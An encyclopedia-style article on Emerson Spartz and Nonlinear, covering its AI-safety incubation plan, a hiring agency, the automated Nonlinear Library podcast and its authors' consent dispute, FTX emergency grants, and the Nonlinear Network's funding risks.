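# Emerson Spartz and Nonlinear: incubating and funding AI safety projects

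## Spartz's views on AI risk and the founding plan of Nonlinear

Emerson Spartz is an American media entrepreneur who co-founded Nonlinear in 2021 with Kat Woods, a serial founder of charities. Nonlinear looks for projects that might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, then funds them or starts them itself. Its projects include an automated podcast, a shared funding application and a prize platform. In 2023 there was a public dispute over how Nonlinear treated its staff.

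Nonlinear works in AI safety, which covers technical research and policy work to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, as well as support for either. Both founders work within effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. Many of them prioritise existential risks, or x-risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. On his forum profile, Spartz calls Nonlinear an "x-risk incubator". An incubator picks promising ideas and helps people turn them into new projects or organisations. Nonlinear announced its incubator on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and on LessWrong, a related site with a long history of debate about AI.

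Spartz was twelve when he started MuggleNet, a Harry Potter fan site, in 1999, and by 2007 it was earning him a six-figure income. Two years later he launched the company that became Dose, which raised about $35 million from investors and ran about thirty websites on material that spread through social media. The sites came to rely on content that had already gone viral elsewhere. Critics called this arbitrage and faulted the company for not licensing or crediting the content. When Nonlinear began, Spartz helped run it part time while investing in start-ups, according to Woods's launch post, *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund* (2021). Woods had co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for charities in global poverty and animal welfare, which had launched 18 of them by the time she gave a talk titled *Nonlinear Network information session*.

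### The case for action

Spartz made his public case for action in a comment under Leopold Aschenbrenner's post of 29 March 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, estimated that there were roughly 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 capabilities researchers. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, while capabilities researchers try to make the systems more capable.

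Spartz saw this as a reason for hope. "Humanity has not tried to solve alignment yet," he wrote, and he urged readers on the sidelines to publish the idea that had sat in their drafts for six months, or to fill in that funding application. He sympathized with the fear that new alignment researchers do more harm than good, and he thought it plausible that the entire field had done net harm so far. (Alignment research can backfire if its results make AI more useful and so speed up its development.) But he argued that with 100,000 people already working on capabilities, one more would make little difference.

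A forum user called Sanjay, who had praised Aschenbrenner's post for its strong opinions, objected that Spartz's comment seemed written to inspire and offered no insight. Spartz replied that he had tried to do both. He thought effective altruists had become so pessimistic that they might do nothing and leave the field to people outside the movement, and he expected this to happen by default. Another commenter was less sure this would be a loss, and suggested that alignment might benefit if many of the effective altruists then working on it made way for others.

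The ratio rests on rough estimates. Aschenbrenner started from the 30,000 people who attended a single machine learning conference in 2021 and judged it plausible that at least 100,000 worked in the field worldwide. The figure of 300 came from another post's estimate of full-time technical safety researchers, which he considered generous. The 100,000 therefore includes everyone who does machine learning, even people whose work has little bearing on general AI systems, while the 300 includes only full-time specialists. The gap was narrower inside the leading companies. Aschenbrenner's rough figures for 2023 were 7 people on OpenAI's team for scalable alignment (methods that would still work on systems too capable for humans to supervise) out of about 400 staff, 10 to 20 out of more than 1,000 at DeepMind, and 20 to 30 out of a little over 100 at Anthropic. These shares range from one in a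 hundred to about one in four. The moderator who selected the post for wider attention added that some research falls in a grey area between alignment and capabilities, which makes any such count difficult. All of these estimates date from early 2023 and should not be read as current headcounts.

Still, a gap a tenth of the size would be enough to show neglect. It is harder to show that neglect is a reason for hope. Aschenbrenner argued that the effort spent on alignment up to then would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so its failure to solve alignment is almost no evidence that the problem is insoluble. That seems right, but it only removes a reason for despair. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, replied in the same thread that alignment may be impossible in principle, because human values conflict, because people, companies and states have opposed interests, and because other animals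 also have a stake. Another reader answered that this sets the target too high, because an AI aligned with almost any psychologically normal person would still be an acceptable outcome for humans. The headcount has no bearing on who is right. Miller drew the opposite lesson from the same number, and thought it more promising for 8 billion people to stop 100,000 developers than to recruit more alignment researchers.

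Spartz's drop-in-the-bucket argument is the weakest part of his case. If one researcher among 100,000 hardly matters, then 300 hardly matter either, and it is hard to see how the field could have done the net harm he finds plausible. Perhaps its benefits were so small that a trivial harm outweighed them, but then there would be little reason to join. Or perhaps a few results from alignment researchers had effects far out of proportion to the number of researchers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses human raters' approval or disapproval to train a model, is an alignment technique, and Aschenbrenner noted that by 2023 all the labs used it or some variant on their current models. A technique like that makes a chatbot both better behaved and easier to sell. In that case, whether a newcomer does good depends on what they work on, however many people are working on capabilities.

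Some researchers have also become much less worried since 2023. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in further speculative alignment work and expected current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article disputes their optimism and argues that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved. But the debate is now about how much progress the effort has made, so "has not tried" is best read as a claim about the time when it was made.

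### The plan of March 2021

Nonlinear was two years old by then, and its founders had started from a similar view that the field had too few people. In an undated fundraising pitch, Nonlinear said that tens of thousands of people were working to make AI powerful and around one hundred to make it safe. It also said that longtermism, the strand of effective altruism that gives priority to the long-run future, had plenty of funding and talent but too few charities to use them. Someone who founded an organisation and hired 100 people from outside AI safety would double the number working on it. Nonlinear's stated goal was to launch dozens of charities and so increase the number of talented people in longtermism tenfold.

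The launch post of 18 March 2021 explains how Woods and Spartz meant to choose what to launch, using a method borrowed from Charity Entrepreneurship. Analysts first collect as many ideas as they can in a spreadsheet. They settle on criteria for judging the ideas, such as cost-effectiveness or likely knock-on effects, and give each criterion a column. They go through the sheet systematically, gathering information on how well each idea meets the criteria. Then they try to rule ideas out by searching for contrary evidence or one decisive consideration against them. Finally, they compare the remaining ideas and work out how to get the best ones carried out.

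The method had a track record in poverty and animal welfare, where a charity can often count vaccinations or bednets. AI safety has far less that can be counted, and one reader guessed that it might take two years or more to learn whether a piece of technical research had worked. Cost-effectiveness estimates made under those conditions are mostly judgement. The spreadsheet is still somewhat useful because evaluators have to ask the same questions about every idea and set aside time to criticise their favourites.

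Woods expected to carry out the winning ideas mainly through grants and requests for proposals (RFPs), in which a funder publicly offers to pay whoever can best carry out an idea it has chosen. To explain the appeal of RFPs, she described a hypothetical programme officer at a large foundation who has plenty of money and a good idea for making AI safer. Ordinary grants go to existing projects, but nobody is working on this idea, or the only team that is seems likely to do it badly. The officer has no time to start an organisation and would find it awkward to talk an existing one into changing course. With an RFP, the officer can announce the idea and offer up to $200,000 to the right team. Organisations that didn't know anyone would pay for such work can then apply, as can individuals. The announcement also spreads the idea.

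The rest of the procedure is standard in the charity sector. The goal can be as broad as reducing malaria in Uganda or as narrow as handing out 10,000 bednets in one district. Applicants send a plan, a budget and a case for their own competence. The funder interviews the strongest applicants, picks one and then checks in, perhaps monthly or yearly. With a prize or bounty, which Nonlinear also came to use, the funder instead promises money to whoever achieves a stated result and pays only once it is achieved.

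An RFP removes the limit that Woods identified, but it works only if somebody capable answers it, which is far from certain in a field with a few hundred specialists. It also needs money, and Nonlinear had set no timetable for issuing RFPs. The idea was not unique to Nonlinear either. A reader pointed out that the Long-Term Future Fund, an established EA grantmaker, was interested in seeking out projects more actively. Another asked what Nonlinear could do better than that fund or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports work on existential risk. The question received forty votes but no reply in the thread.

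### Objections in the thread

Woods wrote in the launch post that attempts to reduce very large risks can easily make things worse. As a safeguard, she offered hundreds of hours of evaluation and a board of five advisers to vet the work: Jonas Vollmer, Spencer Greenberg, Alex Zhu, David Moss and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. She hoped to add people from all the major safety organisations and schools of thought.

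In the comment with the most votes, Brian Tan said that neither founder seemed to have a background in technical AI safety research, and asked how they could rank projects in a field they had not worked in. He suggested that it might be better to hire a full-time researcher with that background or bring one in as a co-founder. Woods replied that Nonlinear would not do technical research and would focus on non-technical projects for now. She was learning machine learning, mainly to talk to specialists, and was assembling a technical advisory board. Nonlinear would wait to make full-time hires until its strategy was firmer.

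Tan then asked what a non-technical AI safety project might be, apart from policy work. Woods suggested finding personal assistants for leading AI safety researchers. If talent is scarce, one can recruit more of it or help the people already there do more. This partly answers the objection, since nobody needs to understand neural networks to recruit a good assistant. But someone still has to decide which researchers are worth helping and whether their time is what the field most lacks, and those are judgements about technical research. Another reader suggested that established AI research organisations advise on which projects mattered and Nonlinear carry them out. Woods said this was already part of the plan, and that one of the first steps would be to ask existing safety organisations for a full list of ideas they wanted done.

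Michael A., another forum user, raised a different concern, that an organisation that looked naive or slapdash could damage the reputations and relationships of others working on AI safety and existential risk. Woods answered that she lost sleep over the possibility of doing harm. The year before, she said, she had considered launching a project and consulted experts. Many liked it, but some were worried. Although their reasons did not convince her, she dropped the project because they had more experience in the area.

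Michael A. approved of the decision and connected it to the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each act alone, the person who most overestimates the value of a harmful action is likely to take it. If ten people could each launch the same risky project and nine rightly judge it harmful, it still goes ahead if the tenth disagrees. Deferring to worried experts, even when their arguments are unconvincing, is a sensible defence. But Woods added that no project would ever win universal approval, and she gave no rule for how much worry should stop one, so the safeguard depended on her own judgement of when to defer.

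Nonlinear also prepared for information hazards, meaning true information that could do damage if it spread, such as a recipe for a pathogen. Before launching projects, it had an intern, Corey Wood, summarise the main writing on the subject, and then published the notes. They recommend first judging how large an effect the information could have and, if it could be large, how many other people already have the information or soon will. If many do, it makes more sense to control how the information is used than to consider withholding it, which is the better option when few people have it. A recruiting service or a podcast of published posts runs little risk of this kind.

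### What Nonlinear incubated

The pitch lists three ideas that Nonlinear had "incubated so far": the Nonlinear Library podcast, a hiring agency for EA organisations, and EA Houses, a listing that matches effective altruists who have spare rooms with others who need them. Only the hiring agency was incubated in the narrower sense of helping outside founders build their own organisation.

The idea for a hiring agency grew out of the assistants that Woods had mentioned in the launch thread. On 17 January 2022 she published what she called a request for founders, *EA needs a hiring agency and Nonlinear will fund you* (Woods, 2022), with two weeks to apply. The offer resembles a request for proposals, in that Nonlinear had chosen the idea and was looking for somebody to carry it out. Whoever it picked would get up to a year's salary, between $30,000 and $150,000 depending on experience and need,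 and coaching from Woods and Spartz, which would begin daily and taper off over one to six months.

Woods argued that an organisation often spends more than 200 hours on a single hire, and that a specialist could take over most of that work. The agency would start with personal assistants. She reasoned that if an assistant raises a researcher's output by 10%, giving each of the ten best researchers an assistant is equivalent to adding one more top researcher. She called the example extremely oversimplified. The 10% is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the assistants' salaries.

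The post covers counterfactual impact, or how much an action changes what would have happened anyway, more carefully. Woods checked who else might fill the gap. One existing service hired assistants only for a few academic institutes, another supplied only remote assistants, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours had given up recruiting and was keen for someone else to do it. She thought ordinary agencies lacked the contacts.

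The agency was eventually founded, but not by the person Nonlinear had chosen, who decided on another career. Woods then encouraged the three remaining finalists to try it together, warned them that the original funding might no longer be available, and gave them a small sum to start. In late April 2022 she announced that Nonlinear had found three people to incubate. Their agency, High Impact Recruitment, offered to advertise jobs, screen candidates and headhunt for posts that were hard to fill. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a grantmaker within the movement, awarded it $73,000. The fund paid the agency's own company rather than Nonlinear, and required a contract that set out which decisions the founders would make and which Nonlinear would make.

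One of the three founders later gave a mixed but friendly account, saying that Woods had been a good coach and a useful reader of grant applications, and had let the founders run the agency as they saw fit. But Nonlinear had provided less legal, software and fundraising support than this founder expected from an incubator, and nobody had signed anything at the outset. The three founders parted after several months, shortly before the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. In January 2026 a reader who was considering a similar service commented on Woods's old post that no such service seemed to have lasted, and that small organisations still lacked the time to recruit properly. The need identified in 2022 may well have been real, even though the agency lasted less than a year.

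Catalyze Impact has since tried a different model of incubation. Its pilot programme, held in London in the winter of 2024/25, supported eleven AI safety organisations as a cohort, with mentors, shared offices and a network of seed funders. Nonlinear had picked an idea and then advertised for a founder, whereas at least some of Catalyze's founders arrived with work under way. TamperSec, which is building a tamper-proof enclosure for AI hardware, had been working full time since September 2024. Much of the cohort's work is technical, the kind that Woods had ruled out for Nonlinear. Luthien, for example, wants to build tools for companies from research on AI control, which seeks safe outcomes even when a model works against its operators. Catalyze let founders choose their legal form, and while most leaned towards a non-profit, at least three set up companies. A cohort spreads the risk of a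 founder leaving, which nearly ended the hiring agency at the start. But Catalyze's announcement lists plans and funding targets, from $50,000 for one group to $1.5 million or more for TamperSec, and doesn't show whether the results were better. Some of these organisations may prove as short-lived as High Impact Recruitment.

### Money

When Nonlinear launched, one donor, whom Woods did not name, paid for everything. Larger grants followed. The EA Forum's reference entry on the organisation lists nearly $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $250,000 from the Future Fund, a grant programme financed by FTX's founders, as of December 2023. An earlier version of the entry lists the same totals for July 2022, so either neither fund gave more in those seventeen months or nobody had updated the figures. Nonlinear has also said that Spartz donates six figures a year. Entrepreneurs in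 the movement often practise earning to give, taking well-paid work so that they can donate much of their income, but Spartz was giving money to an organisation he also helped run.

The two grants come to about $850,000. A single RFP on the scale of Woods's example would have used nearly a quarter of that, and Luthien alone was seeking $500,000 to expand its team. A budget of this size favours projects that are cheap to maintain, and Nonlinear hoped such projects would have what it called passive impact, the good that a project keeps doing with little upkeep once built.

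## The Nonlinear Library: turning forum posts into a podcast

Woods compared passive impact to passive income, such as the rent a landlord collects every month while only occasionally having to fix something. Most good works are more like a job, which pays only while the employee keeps working. A donor, for example, has to give again to do the same good again. But someone who builds a project that runs without them can move on and start another. Woods suggested automating the work, delegating it, writing down an idea that others will go on using, or lending out something one already owns, as the hosts in EA Houses do with their spare rooms. High Impact Recruitment was an attempt at delegation. Her main example of automation was the Nonlinear Library, a podcast of forum posts read aloud by software. Nonlinear advertised for help with an automatic podcast in 2021 and launched the Library on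 19 October that year.

### How it worked

Each day the software picked out popular new posts from the EA Forum, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research. A post needed 25 upvotes on the EA Forum or 30 on LessWrong. The Alignment Forum had no threshold because it had so few posts. A commercial text-to-speech program then turned each post into a podcast episode. In the launch post, *Listen to more EA content with The Nonlinear Library* (2021), Woods wrote that Nonlinear had tried dozens of text-to-speech apps, but they crashed, lost the listener's place or made the listener load a new article every few minutes, which is awkward while driving or washing up. People could listen to a podcast in an app they already had.

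Forum voters, rather than anyone at Nonlinear, in effect chose the episodes. Woods planned almost no moderation and expected to remove a post only if it was a clear information hazard.

Each episode cost about $1, compared with at least $30 if Nonlinear hired remote workers to read it. Woods thought human readers might manage seven articles a week, too few to keep up with new posts, let alone the archives. She later estimated that software could record everything ever posted on LessWrong in two weeks for $6,000, while a human reader would take many years and cost over a million dollars.

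Later prices show a similar gap between software and human narration. In 2023 the narration service TYPE III AUDIO, discussing its *Announcement* on LessWrong, put Microsoft's speech software at about $1 per hour of audio and a more lifelike rival at about $10. *Announcement*, a post by peterhartree, Walker and colleagues (2023) about the EA Forum's own recordings, put professional human narration at $500 per finished hour. The Library's $1 seems to cover only the software, not the time staff spent fixing mispronunciations and formatting errors.

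### The case for more listeners

Woods argued that research usually does good only if somebody reads it and then makes a better decision. Researchers tend to prefer starting new work to promoting what they have finished, so a report that took hundreds of hours may reach only a handful of people. A tool that adds an audience to nearly every post makes all that research more valuable. A few pieces of research matter far more than the rest, and it is hard to know in advance which ones, but a tool that covers almost everything will probably include them. Woods thought that raising the whole EA Forum's readership by 1% would probably do more than one researcher raising their own by 50%. It would add more readers if the forum's readership is more than fifty times the researcher's.

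She illustrated the argument with invented numbers. A researcher spends 100 hours on a report that is relevant to 1,000 of the movement's 10,000 members, and each of those who reads it then does $1,000 worth of good. The post gets 500 views, and a fifth of the viewers finish it. The researcher then spends an hour posting links in Facebook groups, which brings in another 100 readers, and the Library adds 100 listeners with no further work.

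| | People reached | Value | Hours of work | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post alone | 100 | $100,000 | 100 | $1,000 |
| With an hour of promotion | 200 | $200,000 | 101 | about $1,980 |
| With promotion and the Library | 300 | $300,000 | 101 | about $2,970 |

Half of the improvement comes from the Facebook links. The other half comes from the Library, assuming that the 100 listeners would not have read the report anyway and that hearing it does as much good as reading it. If half of them would have read it, and hearing it does only half as much good, the Library adds $25,000 instead of $100,000, and the final figure drops from about $2,970 an hour to about $2,230.

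Some users' accounts support the assumption that people listened in addition to reading. One had heard six posts at five in the morning while walking a baby to sleep. Another wrote after three months that the Library had replaced almost all of their "more vapid listening" and that they would get through an extra 10 to 20 hours of content a week. But a LessWrong user called the Library their preferred way to keep up with the site, which suggests that for some people listening replaced reading.

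The assumption that a listener is worth as much as a reader is weaker. The voice read headings and quotations as if they were part of the surrounding text, and listeners could not see graphs or follow links. The main feed did not link to the original posts either, so anyone who wanted to check a source or read the comments had to search for the post. Users asked for links more than for any other feature, but Woods said the Library's setup made them surprisingly difficult to add.

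The example also assumes that all 100 listeners can use the research, although only one in ten members of the movement can. That assumption is reasonable for readers, who choose a post by its title, but someone who lets a podcast feed run during a workout hears whatever comes next. If the 100 listeners were a random sample of the movement, only about ten of them could use the research.

The near-tripling is unsupported, but the Library could be well worth doing even without it. Each episode costs $1, so a single listener who acted on what they heard could justify the cost of many episodes that nobody finished.

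The upvote threshold fits Woods's argument less well. She was worried about good research that hardly anyone reads, but a post with few readers will rarely collect 25 upvotes, so outside the Alignment Forum the Library mostly brought listeners to posts that were already being read.

### Consent and copyright

Nonlinear did not ask authors before converting their posts. When a commenter raised this at the launch, Woods replied that the bot worked automatically and that the vast majority of authors would want a larger audience. Authors could fill in a form to withdraw one post or all of their work. Kirsten, a forum user whose own posts were eligible, objected that copyright does not work that way.

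Woods gave a utilitarian defence, writing that it was not feasible to ask each author and that more than 99.9% of them would be thrilled. The fewer than 0.01% who were not could opt out, so she considered the potential harm small and the potential benefit huge. Kirsten replied that the forum did not have 10,000 authors, so her own misgivings already disproved the 0.01% figure. She did not mind audio versions in principle, but she wanted to look at a service before it broadcast her work. Another user, Will Bradshaw, added that removing a recording later does not undo its release, and that a single lawsuit could be enough for things to go badly wrong.

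Asking for permission was probably feasible, too. Alex Lawsen noted that anyone able to write a program that collected posts and turned them into speech could probably have it message the authors and wait for a yes. One user admitted that they would miss at least a fifth of such messages. If other authors were similar, the Library would have had gaps but could still have included most posts.

Another defence came from a commenter who felt uneasy about someone turning their posts into a podcast but would happily let readers install a browser extension that read any page aloud. They suggested that the Library gave people early access to that kind of tool. On this view, automated reading is a way to read the existing text, while a human performance is closer to a derivative work.

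The comparison probably explains why so few authors minded. But the Library published recordings under its own name, while an extension only reads a page to the person who asked for it. At launch, the Library also had no automatic way to remove a recording when the author deleted the post. Ryan Carey thought that narrating an entire post probably infringed copyright because it reproduced the whole text and added no commentary. Charles He replied that forum posts had no commercial market for the recordings to damage, and the commenters did not settle the legal question.

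About six months later, Nonlinear released playlists of the most upvoted posts of all time, and Kirsten found her work among them although she had submitted the opt-out form. Woods apologised within minutes and had the recordings taken down. She explained that the main feed's code filtered out authors who had opted out, but the playlists were a one-off and did not use it. From then on, staff would check the opt-out list whenever they made a new channel, so keeping the promise to authors depended partly on staff remembering to check.

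The EA Forum later addressed the problem through licensing. In 2022 its staff proposed, in *Changing Licences on the EA Forum*, to put posts under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a work on stated conditions, citing audio versions as one reason. Several contributors objected to any change that would cover old posts without their authors' consent, and one blogger wanted people to read the work on the blog itself. From 1 December 2022 the forum required new posts to carry a licence that lets anyone copy or adapt them with credit. The requirement did not apply to older posts by default.

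This settled the matter for new posts but not for old ones, and it left authors who disliked the terms little choice but to publish elsewhere. When the forum began narrating its old posts in August 2023, Kirsten asked in a thread by peterhartree and colleagues whether it had permission. Sharang Phadke, one of the organisers, conceded that it did not and said he would email the authors.

### Episodes and listeners

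A listener called mcint found a podcast directory listing 5,791 episodes of The Nonlinear Library from two years, or about eight a day. At Woods's prices, they would have cost about $5,800 to make with software and at least $174,000 with human readers. At seven articles a week, human readers would have finished only about 730 of them in that time. Another directory lists 2,558 episodes on the Library's separate EA Forum feed, but adding the two totals would probably count many episodes twice, because they appear on both feeds.

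The audience is hard to measure. Apple's page for *The Nonlinear Library* shows an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 from only seven ratings. One LessWrong author asked Nonlinear to publish listening figures so writers could compare their posts.

The most comparable figures come from the EA Forum's own narrations, which had several hundred podcast subscribers and drew about 400 hours of listening in June 2023 and 300 in July. TYPE III AUDIO estimated about 9,000 words per hour of audio, so a 3,000-word post takes 20 minutes, and 100 people listening to the end adds up to about 33 hours. June's listening time was therefore enough for only about 12 such posts to reach the audience in Woods's example. The Library's audience could have been larger, since the forum's service was new and the Library was still running and may have kept many listeners. Even so, 100 extra listeners for every post looks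 optimistic.

### The official channels and the closure

Volunteers started reading EA Forum posts aloud in July 2021, a few months before the Library appeared, and published their last post narration in January 2022. The Library went on for nearly three years. The contrast is good evidence for Woods's claim that projects relying on continual human effort tend to fizzle out.

In mid-2023 TYPE III AUDIO and the forum's staff began offering AI narrations of all new posts, a project they said "can be thought of as 'Nonlinear Library 2.0'". The narration announced headings, lists and images, skipped long web addresses, and handled footnotes and specialist terms better. Each episode description linked to the original post. The forum could also put an audio player on the post itself, so readers could find it without knowing about the podcast. LessWrong began trialling the same service in July.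 TYPE III AUDIO had asked Nonlinear what listeners most wanted, and thanked Woods and the Library's team for their advice.

On 26 September 2024, Nonlinear stopped publishing new episodes of The Nonlinear Library. It explained that both forums now had official audio channels, so further episodes would have no counterfactual impact, and it told listeners how to subscribe to those channels.

Nonlinear deserves credit for closing a working project for this reason, since organisations often keep such projects going for the sake of the numbers. But by its own test, it could have stopped sooner. The EA Forum's main audio feed had included new posts with more than 30 points since mid-2023, close to the Library's threshold of 25, so for much of its last year the Library was probably recording many posts that people could already hear elsewhere.

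Woods had warned that passive projects can decay, drift from their purpose or go on doing harm after the founder has left. The Library had a different problem, because a project that can run cheaply and almost unattended is also cheap for others to copy. Its counterfactual impact therefore came mostly from the roughly twenty months before official narration began, and from any part it played in bringing that narration forward. That last effect may be small, because speech software was improving quickly and the forum had already hired human narrators in December 2022. Still, twenty months of audio was probably very good value for a few thousand dollars in software costs.

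The Library also needed more upkeep than the theory of passive impact suggested. Users reported missing posts, older episodes that had vanished and 22-second recordings containing only the introduction and sign-off. When Woods published the case for passive impact in 2022, a commenter objected that it encourages people to automate something quickly and move on, when the largest benefits often come from working on one organisation until it is excellent. Woods answered that the choice depended on the founder's temperament and the kind of project, but conceded that digital automation decays without a maintainer and that building up a single organisation would on average be better than the passive approach.

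The replacement supports this, since running it was far from passive. TYPE III AUDIO said in its *Announcement* that it was updating the software daily in response to feedback. LessWrong's feed was still carrying its narrations in April 2026.

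## Emergency grants, the Nonlinear Network and Superlinear prizes

The Library gave existing research a larger audience for very little money. Nonlinear tried something similar with grant applications, showing each one to dozens of donors instead of one or two. It first did this hurriedly in November 2022, when FTX collapsed and people relying on its Future Fund lost their funding.

### The emergency fund

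*Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022), published on 13 November, offered bridge grants to Future Fund grantees who would benefit substantially from less than $10,000. The third author is Drew Spartz, who had joined Nonlinear full time that April. Nonlinear took the idea from Fast Grants, which funded urgent Covid research. Applicants could fill in the form in under ten minutes. The money came from Nonlinear's operating budget, its founders and outside donors, not from FTX.

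The source of the money mattered because a bankrupt company's estate can sometimes recover payments the company made before it collapsed (a clawback). One commenter described an organisation that receives $100 from the Future Fund, spends $50, and then gets $10 from Nonlinear. The commenter asked whether the estate, in seeking its $100, could take all $60 that was left, including the emergency money. Another reader thought the organisation's bank balance would not affect whether the claim was valid, though it might affect whether anyone pursued it. A third noted that clawbacks take months or years, so anyone who could hold on to the money that long probably didn't need an emergency grant. Drew Spartz had consulted lawyers and investors in distressed debt, and was less worried than some readers, especially about very small grants.

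Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following in the movement, put Nonlinear in touch with a few dozen people who wanted to help. If applicants agreed, Nonlinear put their applications in a database that about 30 other donors could read. The donors discussed the applications in a shared chat and helped one another check them. Some, including Alexander, left the decisions to Nonlinear, while others made their own. Together they gave out roughly $500,000.

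Minh Nguyen, an intern who worked on the fund, counted about 40 applications and 10 approvals by 4 December. About eight applicants needed an answer within a week, and one within three days. Even if all 40 had received the maximum, they would have received less than $400,000 in total. So either many more people applied later or some donors gave more than the announcement offered. Nonlinear did not say which when it reported the fund's total.

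Nonlinear estimated that sharing the applications may have quadrupled the number of people funded and increased donations tenfold. By that estimate, Nonlinear would have raised about $50,000 without sharing them, which is believable for a small organisation, but nobody measured it. Donors who came forward through Alexander already wanted to help and might have found grantees another way. Larger funders were also stepping in, and Nonlinear later sent new applicants to two of them. Nonlinear could have compared applicants who agreed to share with those who refused, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

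### How the Network worked

Five months later, Nonlinear built a funding round on the same idea. *Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application* (KatSpartz, Spartz and Spartz, 2023) announced the Nonlinear Network on 12 April 2023. (KatSpartz was Woods's username on LessWrong.) Dozens of people who were earning to give had told Nonlinear that they wanted to fund AI safety but didn't know where to find projects. Applicants often knew of only one or two funders, and many gave up before they started.

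Applicants could reuse an application written for another funder, even while waiting for that funder's answer. They could ask for anything from a few thousand dollars to several million, for technical or non-technical work. Individuals who wanted to spend time learning about AI safety could also apply. Donors applied to join the Network. About 30 had done so when it opened, and Nonlinear later put the number at about 50.

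After applications closed on 24 May, Nonlinear planned to give each donor access to a database of applications in the areas that interested them, such as forecasting or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models). A donor who liked an application could contact the applicant directly or ask Nonlinear to coordinate. Donors could ignore applications they didn't like, which spared them the awkwardness of rejecting anyone but meant that unsuccessful applicants might never learn what was wrong with their projects.

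Nonlinear never published how many people applied, how many received grants or how much money they got. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that hosted a talk by Woods on the Network, calls the first round successful in its summary but gives no figures. It also mentions plans for later rounds with matching and quadratic funding. In quadratic funding, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and a central pot makes up the difference. A project that receives $1 from each of 100 people gets $10,000, compared with $100 if one person donates the full $100. Organisers usually scale the amounts down to fit the pot. No results from such rounds seem to have appeared, so it is unclear whether they took place.

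### Harmful projects

One reader asked how the Network would keep potentially very harmful projects from getting funded. The Long-Term Future Fund might recognise and refuse such projects, but some donors in the Network might not, and a single mistaken donor is enough to fund one. Readers of Nonlinear's launch post also worried about this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse.

The more donors the Network has, the more likely a project is to find at least one who will fund it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 50 donors independently has a 5% chance of funding a useful project. The chance that all of them decline is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the project has about a 92% chance of being funded. If each donor has a 1% chance of funding a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

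| | Useful project (5% per donor) | Harmful project (1% per donor) |
|---|---|---|
| One donor | 5% | 1% |
| 50 donors who judge independently | 92% | 39% |
| 50 donors in ten like-minded groups | 40% | 10% |
| 50 independent donors, at least two must agree | 72% | 9% |

A useful project is five times as likely as a harmful one to get money when there is one donor, but only a little over twice as likely when there are 50. The Network could still be worth having. If 90 out of 100 applications are useful and 10 are harmful, going from one donor to 50 funds about 79 more useful projects and four more harmful ones. The benefit outweighs the harm unless the average harmful project does about twenty times as much damage as the average useful one does good. This is quite possible in existential risk, where, for example, a clumsy campaign might turn a government against the whole field. *Discussion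 about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* collects a debate that began under Woods's Facebook post about the Network, much of it about whether funders should lower their bar. Its compiler guessed that more than half of the promising projects in governance, policy and communications also carried a real risk of harm.

Donors do not judge independently, because many read the same forums and ask the same experts. If the 50 fall into ten groups whose members always agree, the chances drop to 40% and 10%. If all 50 think alike, the chances are the same as with one donor, and the Network achieves nothing. Agreement among donors reduces both the danger and the benefit, but it does not protect against a mistake they all make, because a harmful project that looks useful to everyone is as likely to be funded as a useful one.

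Nonlinear replied that the donors were giving anyway and would now have better options. This is hard to reconcile with its estimate that sharing had increased donations tenfold. It also said that forum users would harshly criticize a bad idea, but they can do that only if they hear about the grant, and by then the money may be spent. Nonlinear also pointed out that the Long-Term Future Fund makes mistakes too, which is true, but the objection is about how many people are in a position to make them.

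Nonlinear's best reply was that it worried more about what it called the bureaucrat's curse. Authors and start-up founders expect many refusals before somebody says yes, whereas people in effective altruism often give up after one. In one example, a useful project that applies to a single donor fails 95% of the time. Someone who thinks that losing good projects is the bigger problem should accept some bad ones.

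The Network let each donor act alone. Requiring two donors per project would have helped with both problems. The harmful project's chance of being funded would fall from 39% to 9%, while the useful project's would fall only from 92% to 72%.

### Time, waiting and trust

Another commenter had often heard from large funders that all AI safety work worth funding was already funded, and asked what the Network would add. Woods replied that judging a charity is more like judging a start-up than a bridge. Engineers know why bridges stand up, but most investments fail even for the start-up investor Y Combinator, which at least finds out which ones made money. She added that often only one person at a large fund reads an application, so it can be rejected because that person is hungry or distracted. She also said that big funders tend to skip small grants and that applicants outside London and the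 San Francisco Bay Area find it harder to get noticed. Another reader agreed, adding that new projects without connections get stuck because every funder asks why nobody else has funded them yet.

One practical worry in the same thread was that sending every application to many funders would use up more of grantmakers' scarce time. The Long-Term Future Fund received an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021 and 90 a month in early 2023, according to *April 2023*, a report on its grants (Bergal, 2023). Nonlinear's case for more evaluators partly answers this worry, since many of its donors were private individuals whose time the big funds weren't using. But if 50 donors each spent ten minutes on each of 100 applications, they would spend more than 800 hours in total, so it was important to sort applications by interest. If each donor read only a tenth of them, the total would be about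 83 hours.

The other worry was that donors would hold back because they assumed somebody else would pay. This could happen, but the effect would have to be extreme to leave applicants worse off. If it cut each donor's chance of funding a useful project from 5% to 2%, the project would still have a 64% chance of getting money from at least one of 50 donors. Each donor's chance would have to fall to about 0.1% before 50 donors were no better than one with a 5% chance. The donors to the emergency fund had also shared a chat, where they could ask who was paying for what.

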